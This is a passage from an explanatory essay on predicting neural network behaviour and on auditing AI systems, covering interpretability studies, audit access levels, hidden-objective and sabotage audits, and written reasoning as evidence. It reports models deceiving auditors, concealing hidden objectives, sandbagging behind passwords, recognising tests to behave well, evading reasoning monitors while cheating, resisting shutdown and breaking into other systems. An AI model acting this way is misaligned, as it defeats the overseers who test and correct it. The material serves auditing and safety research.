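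To test whether the heads cause the networks to follow the nesting rule, the researchers made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Some heads always attend more to violating positions, and networks with these heads followed the rule less after the ablation, as one would expect. Other heads, which the researchers call sign-matching, attend to violating positions only if the last bracket is itself in violation. Networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule more after the ablation, so these heads had been hindering rule-following.

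That finding depends on which strings the researchers used to sort the heads. The heads that suppressed the nesting rule were sign-matching on the unfamiliar strings. On those strings, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar ones attended to the violations instead. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablating either type tended to weaken the rule. The suppression is real, but it's less clear that the heads used for forecasting caused it.

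The ablations also reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but many networks changed a great deal on unfamiliar ones. Across networks, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other. Li and colleagues suggest that networks contain backup components that can replace a missing head on familiar inputs but are unreliable on others. If so, a researcher who disables a component and sees no change on familiar inputs has learned little about what it does on unusual ones.

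### A second test with English questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. In training, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" became "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". The first rule produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" and the second produces the correct question.

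This time the sign was a head in the first three layers that gave more than 20% of its attention to the main clause's auxiliary in most familiar sentences. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and about 76% of those 59 later followed the main-clause rule. Of all the networks that followed the rule, 85% had such a head. These figures imply that about two thirds of the 79 networks followed the rule, so the forecast was only moderately better than always guessing that a network would. Ablating the heads changed the results by less than one percentage point on average, so the test gave no evidence that they supported or suppressed the rule.

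### Checking whether a model is using its usual mechanism

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a language model would answer a particular question correctly. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and with mechanisms that earlier researchers had found. In one task, the model reads text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" and should continue with "Anna". An internal variable records whether the answer is the first or second name in the text.

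Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, uses value-swapping to make a forecast:

1. Run the model on the new text and copy the internal value, which should be "first" in this example.
2. Insert the value into several texts that the model handles correctly. In "Clara and David went to the shop, and Clara gave a drink to", the answer is normally "David", the second name. With the inserted value it should become "Clara".
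3. Check how consistently the inserted value has the predicted effect. The more consistent it is, the more likely the original answer is to be right.

If the copied value doesn't work in other texts, the model is probably not using its usual mechanism on the new one.

The second method, *value probing*, takes less work. The researchers train a simple classifier on familiar texts to read the variable's value from the activations, then use its confidence on a new text as the forecast. Low confidence means that the activations don't clearly match any of the variable's usual values.

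The five tasks were completing sentences with names, judging whether a price lies in a given range, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. For each task, the researchers introduced two kinds of change that should not affect the right answer but lowered the model's accuracy. Right and wrong answers were equally common in the tests. For four of these changes, the table compares the AUC of counterfactual simulation with that of two established methods. One uses the probability the model gives to its own output. The other is a classifier trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones.

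| Change | Output probability | Activations at end of prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts requested in another language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Distracting text in exam questions | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than the earlier methods'. Its advantage was much smaller on familiar inputs. Value probing was often weak, with an AUC of 0.61 for the names from another language.

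Both methods require someone to know the mechanism already. The gains were large on the name and price tasks, which are well understood. They were small on the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, and for which the researchers knew only how the model selects one of the lettered options. The methods also predict only whether an answer is right, not what the answer will be, though this could still help a company decide which answers a person should check.

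### Whether a predictive feature must be causal

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because the heads in the question-forming networks predicted behaviour but had no measurable effect on it.

The two studies predict different things, which may explain most of the disagreement. Li and colleagues compared many networks and predicted which rule each had learned. A head can be a good sign of the rule without causing it, if the same training tends to produce both. Huang and colleagues followed a single model from one input to the next. A feature that doesn't help produce the model's answers can easily stop matching them when the inputs change, because nothing in the model makes the two match.

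A representation can play a causal role in a model's behaviour and still be a poor predictor of whether the model answers correctly. Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations had strong effects in swapping tests but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes these values properly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake, so they are of little use for predicting mistakes.

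A causal feature seems the safer choice for predicting a network that someone may alter or retrain, because a correlation from the original training may not last. A reliable correlation may be enough for choosing among finished networks.

### Two algorithms for adding on a clock

Even when researchers know that a component matters, they may be wrong about the algorithm it belongs to. The best-known example is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small Transformer does this with the numbers from 0 to 112. The network represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°, which add up to 420°. That is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock.

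Later that year Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that used the same circles differently, by taking the point halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7 o'clock. The numbers 11 and 3 also add up to 2, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, towards 1 o'clock. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through 1 and 7, and every other sum has its own line, so the line determines the sum. Zhong and colleagues named this algorithm Pizza, after the slices between the lines, and named the first one Clock. Networks with ordinary attention learned something like Clock, while networks whose attention was fixed to be uniform learned Pizza.

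Both algorithms give the right answers, but they differ in how strongly the network favours them. If a and b are the angles of the two numbers and c is the angle of a possible answer, the Clock score for that answer is cos(a + b − c). The Pizza score is

|cos((a − b)/2)| × cos(a + b − c).

The extra factor is small when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on a circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and it is hard to tell which line the midpoint is on. The networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers have different spacings. A tester can't tell Clock from Pizza by the answers alone, but can check whether the scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

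### Many explanations for one small network

Zhong and colleagues compared different networks, but a single network can also have more than one acceptable explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to list the candidate explanations and apply the standard tests to each.

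The researchers first looked for *circuits*, meaning subnetworks that do the task when everything else is removed. They found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then assigned a logical operation to each unit in a circuit, wherever the unit's activations were consistent with it. The average circuit had about 536 valid sets of labels, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping values gave exactly the results each algorithm predicts. They found 159 such placements, some for each algorithm.

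The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

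These counts probably overstate the number of really different explanations. For example, a circuit with one unnecessary extra connection counts as a second circuit. The two algorithms that passed the swapping test, however, are different accounts of the same network. The smallest machine that produces a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states, but no comparable result guarantees a unique explanation of a trained network, even when every weight is visible.

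### Same image, different internal organisation

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares networks that produce almost the same output but are organised very differently inside. Each network draws one picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people chose images they liked and a program randomly changed the networks that drew them. The researchers then trained another network in the ordinary way to draw the same picture.

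One of the pictures was a skull. In the Picbreeder network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while the rest still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight usually distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce *fractured* representations, which spread the information about one thing over several unconnected parts. They think these representations are also *entangled*, so that things that should be independent affect each other.

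Someone who saw only the two pictures would have no reason to expect the networks to respond differently to changes. The comparison is good evidence that output doesn't reveal internal organisation. It is weaker evidence about large models, because it covers only a few pictures drawn by tiny networks and because people had selected the Picbreeder images over many generations. Ordinary training on a huge range of data might produce better-organised representations than training on a single picture.

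### How to separate rival explanations

Rival explanations that agree on every test so far may predict different results on a test that nobody has done. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a discussion of Kumar's hypothesis, points out that two representations can match on all observed data and still differ under intervention. Changing the weights was enough to reveal the difference between the two skull networks, and recording the scores as well as the answers was enough for Clock and Pizza.

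Méloux and colleagues had already used interventions, so choosing between the rival explanations they found requires a stricter test. One option is to require an explanation to account for every part of the network and to show that the parts it leaves out have no effect. Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help because several can be about equally simple, and it is hard to see why one extra unit should make an explanation false.

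*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) requires an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations at every layer. However, someone still has to decide which activations count as which step, and many of the rival explanations for "exclusive or" came from making that choice differently.

New inputs can also distinguish between rival explanations that imply different behaviour on them. If the explanations agree about every input and every intervention that anyone cares about, it may not matter which one is right. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world differently but make the same predictions. An engineer can reasonably accept this answer, but it is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users,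 because two explanations could agree on all the inputs tested and disagree about what the model would do in a situation nobody has thought to test.

### The shape of representations as a warning sign

Some researchers look for a measurement that predicts a network's failures without first explaining how the network works, much as doctors can use a blood marker before they understand a disease. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. When an image classifier processes many pictures of dogs, its activations form a cloud of points. The researchers measure the cloud's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions of variation that matter for telling the classes apart.

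Compressing these clouds makes the training classes easier to separate. The researchers express this as a capacity, the number of classes that the network can separate for each dimension of its activations:

capacity = utility × (1 + 1/radius²) / dimension.

The radius measures how widely each cloud spreads, and the utility is lower when the compression is wasteful. When the radius and utility are both 1, reducing the dimension from 10 to 5 doubles the capacity from 0.2 to 0.4. But a network that has discarded most of the variation among dogs may do poorly on a task that depends on it.

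To test this, the researchers trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. They then retrained only the last layer of each network on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Networks with more compressed clouds tended to do worse on the new classes. For one design, MobileNet, effective dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on the new classes, while accuracy on the original training images had a correlation of 0.12. An abstract, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, reports the same pattern across several designs, training methods and datasets.

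Chou and colleagues then applied the measure to 20 publicly available designs, each with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, the standard image collection used to train them. In one network, switching to the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered the effective dimension from 11.4 to 9.2. When the last layer was again retrained, accuracy on a set of flower pictures was 88% with the older weights and 79% with the newer ones.

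Over nine new sets of images, the geometric measures picked the better set of weights 73% of the time, while choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. This gap overstates the advantage of the geometric measures, because reversing the accuracy rule, which here means always choosing the older weights, would have been right about 63% of the time. The geometric measures still did better, and they can be computed for a network that has no older version.

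These forecasts predict how well a network's features will work for new classes after someone trains a new last layer. They don't predict which pictures an unchanged classifier will get wrong.

### Larger models

The networks in the bracket study had between 53,000 and 153,000 parameters, and the question-forming networks had about 19 million. To learn which patterns went with which rule, Li and colleagues also needed many networks trained on the same task. Developers of large language models rarely have hundreds of comparable networks, and they may not know in advance which rules a model might have learned. Individual heads may also matter less in a large model.

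The study of line breaks shows that detailed work on a commercial model is possible. But Gurnee and colleagues chose a narrow task that the model does very well, and its quantities, such as the number of characters in a line, were easy to define. They started from a dictionary of 10 million features. Their earlier attempt without the dictionary made little progress, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent separately. They say the geometric analysis takes researchers a lot of time, and they expect it to be harder for concepts that nobody can place on a simple scale.

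Huang and colleagues used a model of intermediate size and got useful forecasts even where they understood only part of the mechanism. They also tested models of up to 70 billion parameters on recalling facts, and found that a model's confidence in its own output was hardly a better predictor in larger models. Internal signs may therefore still be useful in larger models. To find the mechanisms faster, they suggest having an automated system propose what a group of activations represents, then checking each proposal by value-swapping. The swaps would catch many wrong proposals, but someone would still have to choose the inputs for them.

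## Audits with and without access to a model's internals

An *audit* is a structured evaluation of an AI system, often by people outside the company that made it. Audits can compare the two routes more directly than separate studies do, because investigators with different access can work on the same question about the same model. If someone has planted the answer in advance, it is also possible to check which investigators found it.

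### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access:

- *Black-box* access lets auditors choose inputs and see the outputs.
- *Grey-box* access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens or some of the activations.
- *White-box* access covers all the weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further.
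- *Outside-the-box* access covers information about how the company made and uses the model, including its training data, code and internal test results.

Training data is a separate category because it isn't part of the finished model. An auditor could have the data but not the weights, or the reverse.

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors without access to a model's internals can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They may miss a failure that depends on an unusual input. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault. If a filter blocks harmful outputs, these auditors can't test the model separately from the filter. Auditors with access to the internals can use gradients to search for bad inputs, and can train the model a little further to see whether a harmful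 ability is still there.

Companies have a practical reason to refuse auditors access to a model's weights, because the weights are valuable trade secrets. Casper and colleagues proposed letting auditors run any analysis on the company's own computers without being able to copy the weights. Real audits can be much more restricted. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could address only seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

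White-box access doesn't guarantee success either. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a dishonest trainer could plant a backdoor that changes the output when the input carries a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test of the outputs can find it. For one simple kind of network, they proved that even reading the weights doesn't help.

### Which questions need internals

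Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own neural network, and measured how well the auditor did on three tasks. One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups on average. Access to internals helped little on this task, and more queries helped more, because the answer is the difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs.

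Another task was to catch a developer who reports a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. With only a yes-or-no prediction, the auditor did no better than chance. The auditor was more accurate with access to the score behind the prediction and to the hidden layers, including the one nearest the input, which probably retains information that later layers lose.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models, using transcripts already labelled as honest or not. The table gives the average AUC.

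| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Detectors trained on 100 transcripts with access to one hidden layer did slightly better than detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without it. But the training transcripts came from models instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, such as a model's false claim not to know something dangerous, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access. More training data often slightly worsened detection of these other lies, perhaps because the detectors became more specialised in the original kind.

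For some systems, queries alone are nearly enough for an audit. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had the language model GPT-6 Astra audit 32 small models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Of these, 24 had a planted flaw, such as a risk factor whose effect was reversed. Astra could only submit patient data and analyse the predictions, much like Shlegeris's black-box investigators. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. A simple script found all 24, though its programmers knew which kinds of flaw to look for.

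Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those were real but small irregularities, but 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. In a small comparison on two unflawed networks, access to the weights hardly improved Astra's description of what the model computes. These models have only 25 inputs, so they are much easier to search systematically than a language model.

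### The hidden-objective audit

The best-known comparison on a language model is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. They gave a version of Claude an objective that its users would not want, then asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that the researchers taught Claude about 52 invented biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. *When are concealment features learned*, which analyses an open copy of the model, describes three stages of training:

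1. The model trained on synthetic documents that described the biases.
2. Further training rewarded it for exploiting them.
3. A last round trained it to resist questions about what it was doing.

In the second stage, the researchers rewarded the original model for exploiting some of the biases, but it also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general tendency to give whatever answers reward models would score highly, rather than just a list of habits.

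Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it failed. The researchers found internal features that became active when the model was exploiting the biases, even on innocent questions. They also found that the model would sometimes reveal its objective when they made it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. It had been trained to conceal the objective only in its replies. This method uses only inputs and outputs, but it requires more control over the format than many commercial interfaces allow.

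The experiment doesn't show whether access to internals made the difference, because the winning teams had both internals and training data, and the losing team had neither. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the samples of training data. Separating the two effects would have required one team with only the weights and another with only the data. Four teams of differing skill are also a small sample.

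Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game with AI agents as auditors, which can start afresh as often as needed. A single agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data found the objective 13% of the time. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were important for winning. One agent used an internal feature to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model. However, Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same game.

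The data may also have been unusually helpful, because part of it described the biases in plain language. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might not mention that objective at all.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on many more models, without access to training data. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The versions also differed in how they had learned the behaviour and how thoroughly they had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

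With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, a black-box method, raised this to 58.0%. It used a second language model to write many varied openings of texts, which the audited model continued outside the usual chat format. Of two similar black-box tools, one made the audited model write user messages and reached 53.2%, and the other forced the first words of its replies and reached 51.6%.

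The five internal tools were less useful. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training in concealment. On models with the stronger training in concealment, they did slightly worse than chat alone. One tool, which shifts activations in a direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%, partly because it made models report faults they didn't have.

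An internal tool did help in some cases. One group of models criticised proposed laws on AI, and the investigator noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with them. It succeeded in 8 runs when it had a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks activations down into features that people can label. The tool showed features related to AI regulation, so the investigator asked the models about the subject. But the best black-box tool succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

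These results count against assuming that access to internals makes an audit better. They are weaker evidence about what internals can offer in principle, because the investigator often had the relevant clue and failed to act on it. In one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the same tools better. For the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training in concealment, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

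### Hidden underperformance

An auditor may also need to know whether a model is *sandbagging*, or concealing an ability during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless oddities meant to mislead the auditors, such as using too many double negatives.

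In the first phase, the auditing team read transcripts, tried different prompts and used *probes*, simple classifiers that read the activations. They judged only one of the five models correctly. Studying outputs failed because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model, including its mistakes. The probes correctly pointed to deception in one of these models, but the harmless oddities also triggered them.

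Further training was more effective. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question, its full ability returned. But this sometimes improved the honest models too, so the auditors still got only two of the five right. The method is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Casper and colleagues count further training as white-box access, but an auditor can use it without examining or understanding the internals.

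### When a model recognises a test

Auditors who test a model assume that it treats tests like any other input, but some models' outputs or activations distinguish tests from real use. Suppose that a model misbehaves on 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well on those. Auditors will see misbehaviour in 0.5% of tests, a tenth of the real rate. Running more tests will make their estimate more precise, but won't bring it closer to 5%. In Ashby's terms, the auditors' list of variables omits whether the model recognises an input as a test.

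*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript that shows how this can happen. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work. In a test, someone ordered one of these models to release another AI system without permission. The model refused, which looks like good behaviour, but it wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage and that refusing in a test might earn it more freedom later.

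An auditor correctly separated the three saboteurs from two harmless models in under two hours. An automated agent had produced the transcripts, but its summaries identified only one saboteur. The auditor found the other two by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. None of the three had been trained to hide what it was doing. Treutlein and colleagues suggest testing saboteurs that recognise when they are being tested, because these models might behave well throughout an audit.

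One response is to make tests more realistic, as OpenAI did by replaying real conversations. Another is to change the model's internals. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in 2025, Anthropic wrote that in about 13% of the automated audit's transcripts, the model remarked that it might be in a test. Researchers then looked for directions in the activations that distinguish artificial situations from realistic ones, and suppressed them during tests. The model misbehaved more often in some tests as a result, which suggests that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising the test. The outputs alone could not have shown this. But altering activations can also damage a model's behaviour in other ways, so the rate of misbehaviour after the change isn't a direct estimate of what users will see.

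This method is easier to check on a model whose real behaviour is known. Later in 2025, Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, only when it was being tested. Suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested made it write code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained clues that it was a test. This shows that the method can work, but not that it would catch a deceptive model, because a habit of labelling code is much simpler than a plan to deceive.

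### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, and auditors can learn a lot from it, as they did with the saboteur that refused. But this text is also an output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the rough size of the sum, another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which is the usual explanation in its training texts but doesn't match the computation they had traced.

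Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured this more widely in 2025 by adding hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers compared answers with and without the hint to establish that it had mattered, so they didn't need to examine the models' internals.

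A model can use a hint like this without writing anything down, but harder tasks may require written steps. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that a model that needs such steps to complete a task has difficulty hiding what it is doing. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that year that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating on programming tasks, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when they trained the model to avoid incriminating reasoning, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. Written reasoning is therefore most useful when the task requires it and nobody has trained the model on how the reasoning should look.

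### The dispute over research priorities

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into understanding internals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for more in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal deception or other faults that a model's behaviour doesn't show. He hoped interpretability would reliably detect most problems by 2027, but thought extremely capable AI might arrive just as soon. His evidence included the discovery of millions of features in commercial models and the hidden-objective audit, in which some of the successful teams used interpretability tools. The audit partly supports him, although the successful teams also had training data.

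A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a network with hundreds of billions of weights is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and noted that nobody predicts the weather by following each molecule. They also cited a decade of methods that had seemed promising and then disappointed, including sparse autoencoders. They preferred to study patterns of activity across the whole network rather than individual neurons and circuits. This still requires white-box access, so they disagree with Amodei more about the level of description than about whether to look inside.

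Their argument from size doesn't rule out partial explanations, and Huang and colleagues made useful predictions from mechanisms they only partly understood. But even a tiny network can have rival circuit explanations, which gives some reason to doubt that a complete account is a realistic goal.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has argued for judging each method by whether it beats simpler alternatives on a concrete task. In 2025 his team reported that detectors of harmful requests built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes on new kinds of request, and it reduced its work on sparse autoencoders. Later that year, Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan investigated reports that models were sabotaging attempts to shut them down. Without needing to examine the models' internals, they read the models' reasoning, changed the prompts, and found that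 the models had mostly treated shutdown as an obstacle to their assigned task. The sabotage stopped when the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority.

This standard can favour methods that use a model's internals over black-box methods. For example, auditors can use internals to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested, which is hard to do with prompts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists six approaches in the field, including research organised around concrete tasks like this one and the search for complete understanding.

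I think Nanda's standard is the most useful of the three for deciding what auditors should do now, but it depends on choosing good tasks. Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors would have passed a test on the kind of lie they were trained on, but on one of the other kinds, the detectors for two of the models did no better than chance.
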